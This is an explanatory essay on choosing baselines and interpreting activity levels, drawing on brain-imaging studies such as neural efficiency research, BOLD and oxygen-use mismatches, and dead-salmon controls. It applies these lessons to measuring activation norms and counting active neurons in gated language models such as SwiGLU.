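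The baseline matters much less when researchers compare two tasks directly, because it cancels out. If x and y are the activity in the two tasks and b is the baseline, then (x − b) − (y − b) = x − y. *Medial temporal lobe activation during encoding and retrieval of novel face-name pairs* used one of its own trial types as the baseline and describes the choice as "somewhat arbitrary", but every comparison it reports is between two other conditions. A second analysis with a different baseline gave the same results. A bad baseline may therefore invalidate the claim that a region is active in task X, even if the region can still be shown to be more active in X than in task Y. The claim that a model is working hard on a particular prompt depends on the baseline in the same way.

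### Could rest be a physiological zero?

Marcus Raichle and his colleagues thought that rest could still supply a baseline if they defined it by physiology. In *A default mode of brain function*, Raichle and Snyder (2007) describe how the idea arose. Researchers who compared tasks with rest had expected only increases in activity, because a task should add processing. They also found decreases, in much the same regions whatever the task. One region appeared so often that the group nicknamed it the "medial mystery parietal area". A referee objected that these regions might simply be activated during rest, and that the tasks interrupted this activity.

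To answer this, the group needed a definition of activation that did not depend on a control task. The oversupply of blood that produces the BOLD signal means that a newly active region extracts a smaller fraction of the oxygen delivered to it, so they defined activation as a temporary local fall in this fraction. Positron emission tomography (PET), an older scanning method that uses radioactive tracers, can measure the fraction in absolute terms, which ordinary fMRI cannot. In resting people it is strikingly uniform across the brain, even though blood flow and oxygen use differ almost fourfold between grey and white matter. The group measured it in two sets of resting volunteers and found that the puzzling regions did not differ significantly from the rest of the brain, so by this definition nothing was activated at rest. *RESISTING A RESTing State* (Neurocritic, 2007) quotes a 2001 proposal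 by Debra Gusnard and Raichle that there is "a physiological baseline of the human brain", which researchers can observe in people who are awake with their eyes closed.

Morcom and Fletcher (2007), in *Does the brain have a baseline?*, replied that observations made at rest have "no privileged status as a fundamental metric of brain functioning". Alexa Morcom has pointed out that a uniform balance between oxygen supply and demand does not imply uniform neural activity. Suppose one region receives 100 units of oxygen and uses 40, while another receives 25 and uses 10. Both extract 40%, so both are at baseline, but the first uses four times as much oxygen. According to *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?*, Morcom and Fletcher also argued that nobody had shown that the level of energy use matters for cognitive neuroscience.

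Raichle and Snyder concede that the physiology of rest may be irrelevant to conventional imaging experiments, but they think such experiments will eventually run out of things to find without it. Their case for studying the resting brain is strong, but it doesn't provide a state of zero mental work. They don't claim it does, since their main point is how busy the resting brain is. Morcom and Fletcher's objection is the one that matters for inferring effort from activity.

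Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025) wrote *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to a light-based method that measures the same blood response as fMRI. They call rest "a very poor control condition" in general, because one person may be thinking about a shopping list and another about a recent argument. They make an exception for simple movement, where keeping the hand still is a reasonable comparison. Otherwise they recommend a control task that matches the main task as closely as possible, and they warn that no single control suits every experiment.

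Poor controls can also affect later analyses. Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, trained decoders on about 26,000 brain maps from many studies. The decoders did better with only the positive values in each map, and the researchers suspect that dropping the negative values reduces the influence of poorly specified control conditions.

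### Subtraction and pure insertion

Comparing two matched tasks in this way is called cognitive subtraction. The tasks have the same kind of input and response but differ in one mental process, and the researcher attributes the difference in activity to that process. The method comes from reaction-time experiments. In Raichle and Snyder's example, a person presses a key when a light appears, and in another condition decides what colour the light is before pressing. If the two responses took 300 and 450 milliseconds, the colour decision would take 150 milliseconds, provided that adding it leaves the key press unchanged. This assumption is called pure insertion.

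Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction*, argue that pure insertion does not hold for the brain. They studied the inferotemporal cortex, which responds when people recognise objects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that activity there is 10 when a person neither sees an object nor retrieves a name, 12 when they only see an object, 10 when they only retrieve a name, and 15 when they name an object they see. Subtracting seeing from naming gives 3, which looks like the contribution of name retrieval. But retrieving a name on its own adds nothing, so the 3 comes from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. Friston and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment, where name retrieval strongly changed the region's response to objects but did not activate the region by itself. Because they varied both factors, in a factorial design,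 they could measure the interaction instead of assuming it was zero.

Comparing false answers with true ones in a language model relies on the same assumption. The difference measures the extra processing that lying requires only if the model does everything it would do to answer truthfully and then something more. A model told to give a wrong capital for France might retrieve "Paris" and then avoid it. But it might also pick another city without retrieving "Paris", in which case the difference is between two separate processes.

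The residual stream is a running sum, but this does not guarantee pure insertion, because later layers take the sum as input and an early addition changes what they compute. The norm, or length, of the sum also depends on the directions of the vectors added. If one process adds a vector of length 4 and another adds one of length 3, the total has length 7 when they point the same way, 5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposed. An extra process can therefore reduce the norm even if it leaves everything else unchanged.

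### Candidate baselines for a language model

A language model has no resting state like that of a person lying awake in a brain scanner. It computes nothing between requests, and it needs at least one token to compute anything. Even the smallest input, a single start-of-text token, is a particular token in a particular position. The forum post that likens neuron activation to energy use proposes defining a resting state for a model, but any such state would depend on the choice of input.

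Researchers have at least five things to compare an activation total with, and each one removes different influences.

| Baseline | Removes | Leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical zero | Nothing | Prompt length, token identity, position, language, chat formatting |
| Average over a corpus | Whatever is constant across the corpus | Every way in which the prompt differs from typical text in the corpus, including all five above |
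| Matched control prompt | Length, position, language and formatting, if the match is good | The identity of the tokens that differ |
| Same prompt, different instruction | The same four, if the instructions match in length, and the wording of the question | The wording of the instruction, and differences between the answers |
| Same network with random weights | Effects of the architecture and of the input that need no training | Everything learned, including responses to rare words, languages and chat markers |

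Zero is a meaningful baseline for some measurements. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream, and an SAE feature at zero adds nothing to the SAE's approximation. But an entry of the residual stream might be near 3 on almost all text, which would make 0 the unusual value. Sums over tokens also grow with prompt length. A 200-token prompt with an activation of 5 on each token has a total of 1,000, twice that of a 50-token prompt with an activation of 10 on each. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length, but not for any difference in activations between early and late positions.

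Subtracting **a corpus average** corrects for entries that are always large. The researcher runs the model on a large sample of text, averages the hidden states, and subtracts this average from each hidden state before taking the norm. Because the norm is taken after subtracting, the baseline does not cancel out when two prompts are compared, unlike in the face-name study. Suppose the average is (3, 0) and two prompts give (4, 0) and (3, 2). Their norms are 4 and about 3.6, so the first looks more active. After subtraction, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), with norms 1 and 2, so the second looks more active.

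The result also depends on the corpus used to compute the average. Chat messages are wrapped in special markers that ordinary web pages lack, so any chat message may look unusual compared with an average over web text, whatever the model is doing. Computing a separate average for each position, language or format would help, if there is enough text to estimate each one.

**A matched control prompt** is closer to what Jones and colleagues recommend. "What is 17 + 25?" and "What is 17 × 25?" have the same layout, language and digits, and should have the same number of tokens. The multiplication is harder, but the model may also respond differently to "+" and "×" for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A factorial design that includes easy and hard versions of both sums and products can help here too. Translations are harder to match, since the same sentence often takes more tokens in one language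 than in another.

**Changing only the instruction** has a good precedent in brain imaging. *Imaging neuroscience* (Friston, 1998) describes an experiment in which people watched moving dots and, on alternate showings, were asked to look for changes in the dots' speed. The speed never changed, so the dots were the same in both conditions, but early visual areas influenced a motion-sensitive area more strongly when people were attending to speed.

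A language model's instructions are part of its input, so even Azmain's "correctly" and "incorrectly" may produce different activations wherever they appear. One could check this by also placing each word in a remark that has no bearing on the answer, such as "The last form was filled in incorrectly." If "incorrectly" raised the total activation by 2 as an instruction and by 1.5 in the remark, only 0.5 could be attributed to its use as an instruction.

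The position of the instruction also affects the comparison, because in most language models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the instruction follows the question, the activations on the question are identical in both versions of the prompt, and any difference can only appear later. Activations measured on the answers reflect differences in the answers' wording and length. A researcher can avoid this by giving the model the same answer in both versions, but that answer will be less likely under one of the instructions, which may itself affect the activations.

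### One false answer, several verdicts

Suppose a model's mean activation is 10 when it gives a false answer, 8 when it gives a true one, and 12 when it copies a text.

| Comparison | Baseline value | False answer relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical zero | 0 | +10 |
| True answers | 8 | +2 |
| Copied text | 12 | −2 |
| Corpus of half true answers, half copying | 10 | 0 |
| Corpus of nine-tenths true answers, one-tenth copying | 8.4 | +1.6 |

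The false answer can look high, low or ordinary depending on the baseline, even though the model hasn't changed. The true answers are the right baseline for testing whether false answers differ from them, and subtracting the same number from both doesn't change the gap of 2. Copying is among the easiest tasks for a language model, so if it produces the highest activation of the three, the measure is probably not tracking effort, and an alarm set at 9 would go off whenever the model quoted a document.

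Ratios are less stable than differences. Measured from zero, activation is 10 on the false answer and 8 on the true one, so the false answer is 25% higher. If the researcher subtracts 6 units that are present on any text, the values become 4 and 2, and the false answer is twice as high. Ratios of counts also shift with the threshold. If 400 components are active in one condition and 100 in the other, the ratio is four to one. Lowering the threshold might add 300 components that are active in both, which would make the counts 700 and 400 and the ratio 1.75. A fourfold difference like the one Azmain reports therefore needs to be stated with its threshold.

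### Networks with random weights

The argument for using random networks as a control is named after a dead salmon. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put the salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found locations in its brain that appeared to respond. A scan contains many locations, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty will appear to respond by chance unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

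*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model, can look just as plausible when the model's weights are randomised. Probes, which are classifiers trained on hidden states, recover information from random networks with high accuracy. SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers have produced features that seemed interpretable. Searches for circuits, the small subnetworks meant to explain a behaviour, have returned several incompatible answers for random toy networks. Even causal abstraction, which intervenes on parts of a network to test whether they match the steps of a proposed algorithm, can find a match in a random network.

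The paper proposes a test that works with any of these methods. The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures the finding, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. They then apply the same method to B copies of the network with randomised weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as large as in the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

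In one trial of the test, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random versions of it at any layer. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which vectors go with praise. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the trained model's middle layers did better than the random versions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the vectors that represent the input tokens.

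The trained model did better in a third trial, in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and this share fell to 38% after the vectors passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers.

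One could run the same test on an activation norm. T might be the gap between the average norms on false and true answers, divided by the spread of norms across prompts. Dividing by the spread adjusts for the overall scale of the activations, which in a random network depends on the choice of initial weights. If 3 out of 100 random copies, given the same texts, had a T at least as large as the trained model's, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04.

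The paper also suggests controls that take less compute, such as randomly rotating the hidden states. But rotation doesn't change an L2 norm, so it can't be used to test one. Every rotated copy would tie with the original, and p would always be 1. Shuffling the "true" and "false" labels would show whether the gap is larger than chance, but a gap caused by longer false answers would easily pass that test.

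Comparing against random weights can't rule out every other explanation either. Training teaches a model to respond to rare words and chat markers as well as to questions, so a norm that rises with rare words could exceed the result from every random copy. Interpreting that result as effort is a mistake the paper calls a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it. Avoiding it still requires matched prompts, which the researcher can run through both the trained network and its random copies.

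## Whether less activity means efficiency or less effort

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a difference in activity can have several explanations. If two people solve the same puzzle and one shows less brain activity, that person may be good at puzzles and need less processing, or may not be trying very hard. More activity could likewise come from extra effort or from a clumsy method. Brain-imaging researchers have used all of these interpretations, and the same ones are possible for language-model studies that link activation size to difficulty.

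### The neural efficiency hypothesis

In 1988, Richard Haier and colleagues used PET to measure how much glucose people's brains consumed during Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (Dunst, Benedek and colleagues, 2014) reports that people with higher scores tended to use less glucose, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.84 depending on the brain area. Only eight men took the test in the scanner, so a correlation of −0.48 could be due to chance. Haier's group later found that practice also lowers glucose use. They proposed that more intelligent people's brains work more efficiently, which became known as the neural efficiency hypothesis.

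*Intelligence and neural efficiency* (Neubauer and Fink, 2009) reviewed the research that followed. Of 54 studies, 29 supported the hypothesis and 16 supported it only under certain conditions, such as for one sex or for easier tasks. The other 9 found more activity in more intelligent people. Neubauer and Fink concluded that the effect appears mainly in frontal areas, on tasks that a person finds easy or moderately hard. They suggested that on very complex tasks, more intelligent people use more of their brain's resources and so show more activity.

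This revision fits the evidence better but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because researchers can interpret low activity in an able person as efficiency and high activity as greater effort. They can still test the hypothesis if they specify beforehand how difficult a task must be for the relationship to reverse, but that threshold is hard to set because it depends on the person.

Dunst and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting the difficulty for each group. They scanned 28 people with an average IQ of 93 and 30 with an average of 123 while they completed number series. An easy series was 25, 28, 27, 30, 29, 32 (the next number is 31), and a hard one was 32, 34, 16, 38, 8, 42 (the next is 4). The lower-IQ group received easy and medium series, and the higher-IQ group received medium and hard ones. The aim was for each group to solve about 80% of its easier series and 50% of its harder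 ones. The lower-IQ group actually solved 62% and 48%, and the higher-IQ group solved 68% and 45%, with no significant difference between the groups.

Both groups worked on the medium series, which allowed the usual comparison on identical problems. The higher-IQ group solved more of these problems (68% against 48%), answered about six seconds faster, and had less activity in the right insula. The groups' brain activity did not differ significantly when each worked at its own level. Dunst and colleagues concluded that neural efficiency reflects how demanding a task is for the person doing it.

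Dunst and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The insula difference passed only a lenient statistical threshold and would not have been significant after the standard correction for testing many locations. Finding a weak difference in one comparison and none in another also does not show that the two comparisons differ. Dunst and colleagues infer that the groups made equal effort at matched difficulty, but they measure effort by brain activity, so they assume that brain activity reflects effort, which a test of effort would have to establish.

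Other results are also inconsistent. An earlier PET experiment by Larson and colleagues, which Dunst and colleagues discuss, also matched difficulty to ability, using a task of repeating digits backwards. On the harder version, metabolic rates rose in more intelligent people and fell in less intelligent people. Lipp, Benedek and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain*, asked 40 adolescents to compare rotated arrows. Intelligence did not correlate significantly with activity in any region that became more active during rotation. But in a region towards the back of the brain that became less active, activity dropped more in the less intelligent adolescents. In the experiment by Dunst and colleagues, the insula was also less active during reasoning than during the control task, but the drop was larger in the more intelligent group.

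### What "efficiency" leaves unexplained

In *Is "efficiency" a useful concept in cognitive neuroscience?*, Poldrack argues that attributing lower activation to "efficiency" redescribes the difference without explaining it. If low activity is the only evidence that a brain is efficient, using efficiency to explain the low activity is circular.

The word "efficiency" is more useful when researchers measure results and costs separately. *A pupillometric study of developmental and individual differences in cognitive effort* describes cognitive efficiency as the relationship between the quality of a performance and its costs, such as effort. In brain imaging, researchers often have to use activation as a proxy for those costs.

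*Neural Mechanisms of Willed Attention Control* explicitly treats brain activation as the cost in a measure of efficiency. It compares trials on which people chose where to attend with trials on which a cue told them. It then divides the difference in how accurately a classifier could decode the direction of attention by the difference in BOLD activation, and calls the result neural efficiency. For example, an accuracy difference of 0.06 and an activation difference of 0.3 would give an efficiency of 0.2. If the activation difference halved to 0.15, efficiency would double to 0.4, even if the activation difference shrank only because people decided faster. At an activation difference of 0.01, efficiency would be 6. Dividing a language model's accuracy by its activation norm would raise the same problem, because the ratio measures efficiency only if the norm measures a cost.

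Poldrack lists several possible causes of a difference in activation. Pernet (2014), in *Re-interpreting BOLD signal activation levels*, suggests ways to test each one.

Groups can also differ in activity because they use different mental processes or perform at different levels. A child with Tourette syndrome may be suppressing tics while doing the experimenter's task, and this second task, which other children don't have, could account for the extra activity. People who make more mistakes may also be reacting to them, or giving up. Pernet recommends adjusting the difficulty during the experiment so that everyone succeeds at a similar rate, and asking people afterwards how they did the task.

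Lower activity may reflect a different method of reaching the same answer. One reader might pronounce an invented word by sounding out its letters, while a more skilled reader uses its resemblance to a familiar word. Describing the skilled reader's lower activity as efficiency would hide this difference. The brain might also represent the same information with many active cells or with few, and Pernet expects a larger BOLD signal when many are active. Measuring how similar the activity patterns for different items are can help detect a change in representation that total activity would miss.

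Less activity may also reflect a different network organisation. *Neural correlates of cognitive efficiency* (2006) found that the prefrontal cortex had more influence over other regions in slower people than in faster ones, and suggested that performance depends on how efficiently regions interact. Total activity in each region would not reveal this. Rasero and colleagues (2024) point out that, according to computational theory, the same pattern of activity can arise from many different networks.

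The remaining two explanations, differences in duration and in energy cost, have each led to a dispute about what fMRI measures.

### Time on task

Pernet repeats Poldrack's examples of two ways in which one group's neurons could do less than another's. If the first group's neurons fire 20 times a second for 100 milliseconds, each produces two spikes. The second group's neurons would produce one spike each if they fired 10 times a second for the same 100 milliseconds, or 20 times a second for only 50 milliseconds. The blood response takes several seconds, so it blurs these two cases together. Mumford, Bissett and colleagues (2024), in *The response time paradox in functional magnetic resonance imaging analyses*, warn that changes in intensity and changes in duration can give identical fMRI signals, so a region that works for longer can look as if it is working harder.

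In 2011, Jack Grinband and colleagues used this point to challenge the theory that activity near the front of the brain's midline signals conflict between possible responses. This activity rises in the Stroop task when the word and the ink colour conflict, but people also take longer on these trials. Grinband's team found that the activity increased with time on task and was not sensitive to conflict or to the likelihood of an error.

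Supporters of the conflict theory replied in *Errors of interpretation and modeling* that these findings agree with the theory's predictions. They reasonably object to the assumption that mismatched trials always involve more conflict than matched ones. If someone is unusually slow to name the colour of RED printed in red, the cause might be conflict, perhaps brought on by wandering attention. Conflict would then cause both the delay and the activity, so removing the effect of time would also remove part of the effect of conflict.

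Later experiments have not settled the dispute. Weissman and Carp, in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, found that the extra activity on conflict trials fits time on task better than it fits conflict. Beldzik, Domagalik and colleagues (2015), in *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response Conflict are not Sensitive to Time*, had people respond with eye movements and found conflict-related activity that did not depend on time. Time on task can clearly produce differences in activity, but it probably doesn't explain all of those between hard and easy trials.

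Researchers can correct for differences in duration. Grinband and colleagues (2008) used simulations and real scans to show that modelling the duration of brief neural activity can separate it from intensity. Pernet simulated one brain location where only intensity varied and another where only duration did. The analysis that worked best overall combined response times with some flexibility in the shape of the blood response. Dunst and colleagues more simply analysed only the first 15 seconds of each problem. The correction is easier still in a language model, because researchers know exactly how many tokens went into a total.

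### When the signal and energy use disagree

One group could also use more energy than another for the same computation. In examples Pernet quotes from Poldrack, groups may differ in how much neurotransmitter their neurons release, how their blood vessels respond to neural activity, or how much their cells rely on oxygen to produce energy. Children's brains, for instance, get more of their energy from a process that doesn't use oxygen. The BOLD signal could therefore differ between children and adults even if their neurons did the same thing.

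The BOLD signal may also change in the opposite direction from energy use. Take again a region that receives 100 units of oxygen and uses 40. Suppose a task makes the region use more energy, raising its oxygen use by 3.1%. If blood flow rises by 6.5%, the region extracts about 38.7% of its supply instead of 40%, so more oxygen stays in the blood and the BOLD signal goes up. If blood flow doesn't change, the region extracts about 41.2%, and the signal goes down.

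In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2023; published in *Nature Neuroscience* in December 2025), Epp, Castrillón and colleagues tested how often this happens. They scanned 40 healthy people while they did arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, did an undemanding control task and rested. In the same session they recorded the ordinary BOLD signal and separately measured blood flow and oxygen extraction, from which they calculated oxygen use in each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.

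Where the BOLD signal rose during arithmetic, blood flow was on average 6.5% higher than in the control task and oxygen use was 3.1% higher, consistent with the usual interpretation. Where the signal fell, Epp and colleagues found no significant average change in blood flow or oxygen use. In individual voxels, the signal and oxygen use often changed in opposite directions.

| Comparison | Signal rose, oxygen use fell | Signal fell, oxygen use rose |
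|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic against control task | 31% of voxels with a rise | 66% of voxels with a fall |
| Arithmetic against rest | 36% | 52% |
| Memory against control task | 12% | 54% |

Some voxels had a higher BOLD signal during recall and a lower one during arithmetic, but their average oxygen use rose in both tasks, by 3.5% and 1.7% respectively. A researcher with only the BOLD signal would have concluded that these voxels became less active during arithmetic. Selecting voxels with large signal changes did not help, because mismatches between signal and oxygen use were about as common in those voxels as in ones with small changes. A replication with ten people, designed to rule out errors from combining scans of different resolution, found mismatches in 40% of voxels.

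Noise in the oxygen estimates may explain a large part of these figures. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that the oxygen estimates vary much more than the BOLD signal, and that 77.2% of voxels had no statistically significant change in oxygen use across the group. For example, if oxygen use really rose by 3% in every voxel, but each estimate had a standard error of 6 percentage points, about 31% of the estimates would fall below zero, creating apparent mismatches where none exist.

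The 66% figure for falling signals is harder to explain this way. If oxygen use didn't change, noise would put about half of the estimates above zero, so 66% suggests either some real increases or errors in the same direction across many voxels. One reviewer of the reanalysis also pointed out that a statistically insignificant change is not evidence of no change. Another asked whether the reanalysis had added noise by calculating oxygen use differently from Epp and colleagues, who had chosen their method to limit noise. The true proportion of mismatches is therefore still unknown, and could be well below 40%.

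A fall in the BOLD signal is thus weak evidence that a region used less energy. This affects the insula result of Dunst and colleagues and the result of Lipp and colleagues, which both depend on such falls, but not Haier's early findings, because PET measured glucose use more directly. The problem also weakens the forum post's analogy with brain scans, since fMRI doesn't normally measure energy consumption either.

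### Compensation or inefficiency in ageing and training

Research on ageing has had a similar problem for about 25 years. Older adults often have more activity in the prefrontal cortex than younger adults doing the same task. According to *25 years of neurocognitive aging theories* (McDonough, Nolin and Visscher, 2022), researchers interpret the extra activity as compensation for decline elsewhere in the brain if it goes with better cognition. They interpret it as inefficiency if it goes with worse cognition or is unrelated to cognition.

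Performance is a better guide to which explanation is right than activity alone, but it can still mislead. People on crutches walk more slowly than people without them, although crutches help them walk. Similarly, the older adults with the most decline might need the most compensation, so their extra activity would go with poor performance even if they would do worse without it.

Alexa Morcom and Richard Henson more directly tested one compensation theory, that activity shifts from the back of the brain to the front with age to make up for declining abilities. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Cognitive Consequences of Age-Related Increase in Brain Activity* (2018), they analysed scans of adults aged 19 to 88 doing two tasks. They reasoned that if the extra prefrontal activity helps, its pattern should carry additional information about how well people perform. Prefrontal activity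 did increase with age in both tasks. But McDonough and colleagues report that its patterns carried less information about performance in older people, and added nothing to what activity in sensory areas already predicted. This is good evidence against compensation in those tasks.

*The Effects of Cognitive Training on Brain Network Activity and Connectivity* (van Balkom, van den Heuvel and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of older adults and people with neurodegenerative diseases. Eight of them reported how training changed the amount of activity during a task, which increased in five studies and decreased in three. The decreases fit the view that training makes the brain efficient, and the increases fit the view that it helps people engage more of their brain.

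Whether activity rises or falls may depend on who was training and what they practised. Four of the five studies with increases involved people with multiple sclerosis or Parkinson's disease who trained several abilities at once. All three studies with decreases trained a single ability, in healthy older adults or people with Alzheimer's disease. Eight studies are too few to tell which of these differences matters, if any.

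### Designs that separate the readings

Comparing people who solve the same problems equally well in the same time ensures that lower activity doesn't just reflect worse performance. But the person with less activity may still have made less effort, because efficiency and low effort often go together. A fluent reader, for example, needs little effort to read a simple sentence. To find out whether someone is holding back, an experimenter can offer a reward or ask for maximum exertion, as Maramotti and colleagues did. If both activity and performance then go up, the person had probably been withholding effort. If neither changes, they may already have been at their limit, or the task may have been too easy for extra effort to help.

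Raising a task's difficulty in steps helps with this last problem, because it shows how activity and performance change together. Here are invented figures for two people.

| Load | A's activity | A's correct answers | B's activity | B's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 97% |
| 2 | 5 | 96% | 7 | 88% |
| 3 | 6 | 92% | 7 | 70% |
| 4 | 7 | 86% | 5 | 45% |

An experiment that used only the first load would find A more efficient, and one that used only the fourth would find that A works harder. All four loads together suggest that B needs more activity for easy problems, reaches a limit at around the third load, and then partly gives up. A 2002 experiment by Rypma and colleagues, which Dunst and colleagues cite, found a pattern somewhat like this. In part of the prefrontal cortex, activity increased with difficulty in people who did well, while people who did badly had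 higher activity overall but hardly any increase.

Increasing the load usually increases response time as well. In Lipp and colleagues' arrow task, increasing the angle between the arrows from 45 to 180 degrees reduced correct answers from 97% to 74% and raised average response time by 38%, from 1.32 to 1.82 seconds. Activity also increased in several brain areas. Studies that vary load therefore need to correct for time on task, because the increase in activity may only reflect the longer time people spend on harder problems.

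Researchers also need to state their predictions in advance. McDonough and colleagues note that most brain-imaging studies of ageing were not preregistered, so nobody can tell whether the researchers chose their theory after seeing the results. They recommend registering predictions about which regions will change and in which direction, and designing tests on which competing theories disagree. For the revised efficiency hypothesis, such a prediction might be that abler people will have less frontal activity on problems they solve more than 80% of the time, and more on problems they solve less than half of the time. If they had more activity on the easier problems, that would count against the hypothesis, and nobody could explain it afterwards as greater investment.

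## What gated activation functions do to counts and magnitudes

Varying load or reward can separate efficiency from low effort only if the researcher can measure activity. Software can record the value of every neuron in a language model exactly, but the researcher still has to decide which values count as active and whether a value of 4 means the same thing in different neurons. Early transformers allowed a natural way to decide which neurons were active, but most current models don't.

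### From exact zeros to gates

The original transformer used ReLU, so a neuron with a negative input has an activation of exactly 0 and adds nothing to the residual stream. A researcher can therefore count active neurons by counting nonzero activations, without choosing a threshold.

Later models have largely replaced ReLU with smoother functions. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Both return roughly x for large positive inputs and roughly zero for large negative ones, but a small negative input gives a small negative output. The lowest value is about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. According to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), these functions do not naturally produce zeros, so a count of nonzero values would include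 practically every neuron.

Gating adds a further complication. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which computes

h = SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x), with output W_d h.

Here x is the token's vector as it enters the block, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each neuron has one row in W_g, one row in W_u and one column in W_d. The row of W_g produces the neuron's gate input, and the row of W_u produces a second number, the up-projection. The neuron's activation is the up-projection multiplied by SiLU of the gate input. The block multiplies the neuron's column of W_d by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

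A SwiGLU block has three matrices instead of the older block's two, so Shazeer cut the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. Raw counts of active neurons are therefore not comparable between gated and ungated models of the same size. After full training, log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with ReLU. Shazeer did not explain the improvement.

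SwiGLU has since become standard in open models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, and *Prox* (2026) adds Mistral. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, a close variant with GELU in place of SiLU.

*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) shows how much the count of nonzero activations depends on the activation function. Ge trained mixture-of-experts models in which every expert has two parallel branches, one using SwiGLU and the other using squared ReLU, which applies ReLU and squares the result. In the largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, 85.75% of the activations in the squared-ReLU branch were exactly zero, compared with about 0% in the SwiGLU branch. Both branches received the same vector for each token, so counting nonzero activations would show about 14% of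 neurons active in the squared-ReLU branch and nearly all of them active in the SwiGLU branch.

Exact zeros let software skip work only in the output matrix, because the zeros can be identified only after multiplying by the input matrix. In Ge's design, the output matrix of the squared-ReLU branch accounts for a quarter of an expert's multiplications, so skipping 85.75% of that quarter saves 21.44% of the total.

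The count can also change greatly while a model's abilities stay roughly the same. *Event-Driven Language Models* describes TurboSparse, a method that replaces SiLU with ReLU in the gate, adds another ReLU to the up-projection, and then trains the model further. The altered models recover most of their original benchmark performance, although many of their activations are now exactly zero.

### Which neurons count as active

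Suppose a neuron has a gate input of 4 and an up-projection of −2. SiLU(4) is about 3.93, so the activation is about −7.9. This large activation subtracts about 7.9 times the neuron's output column from the residual stream, but a rule that counts only activations above zero would count the neuron as inactive.

Now suppose the gate input is −1.28 and the up-projection is −20. SiLU(−1.28) is −0.28, its minimum, so the gate looks closed. But −0.28 times −20 is about 5.6, a strong positive activation.

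An up-projection as large as −20 may be rare, but negative gate values matter in real models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B whose output column points away from "again". When "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", the neuron's gate value is slightly negative and its up-projection is positive. The resulting negative activation makes "again" more likely, an effect that anyone treating SiLU as a slightly rounded ReLU would miss.

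The table shows five invented neurons, including the two examples above.

| Neuron | Gate input | SiLU of gate input | Up-projection | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.93 | −2 | −7.86 |
| 2 | −1.28 | −0.28 | −20 | 5.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.86 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | −4 | −0.07 | 3 | −0.22 |

The number of active neurons depends on what one counts and where one puts the threshold.

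| Counting rule | Active neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU of gate input above 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Activation above 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Absolute activation above 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Absolute activation above 0.1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Absolute activation above 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Absolute SiLU of gate input above 1 | 1, 3 | 2 |

Two counting rules can give the same total while counting different neurons. With a threshold of 1, counting by gate value and counting by activation both give two, but the gate rule includes neuron 3, which contributes almost nothing, and leaves out neuron 2, which contributes a lot.

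Mu, Feng and colleagues used the gate rule in *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (2024) to explain why models do better when the prompt includes translations of the input into other languages. They counted a neuron as active if its SiLU output was above zero, and averaged the share of active neurons over the tokens the model generated. In Qwen-14B, about 27% of neurons were active during translation. On German questions about whether one sentence follows from another, adding translations raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.7%, and the share of active neurons fell from 29.5% to 29.3%. Mu and colleagues interpreted such falls as "more focused" activation and compared them to synaptic pruning, in which a maturing brain removes connections it seldom uses.

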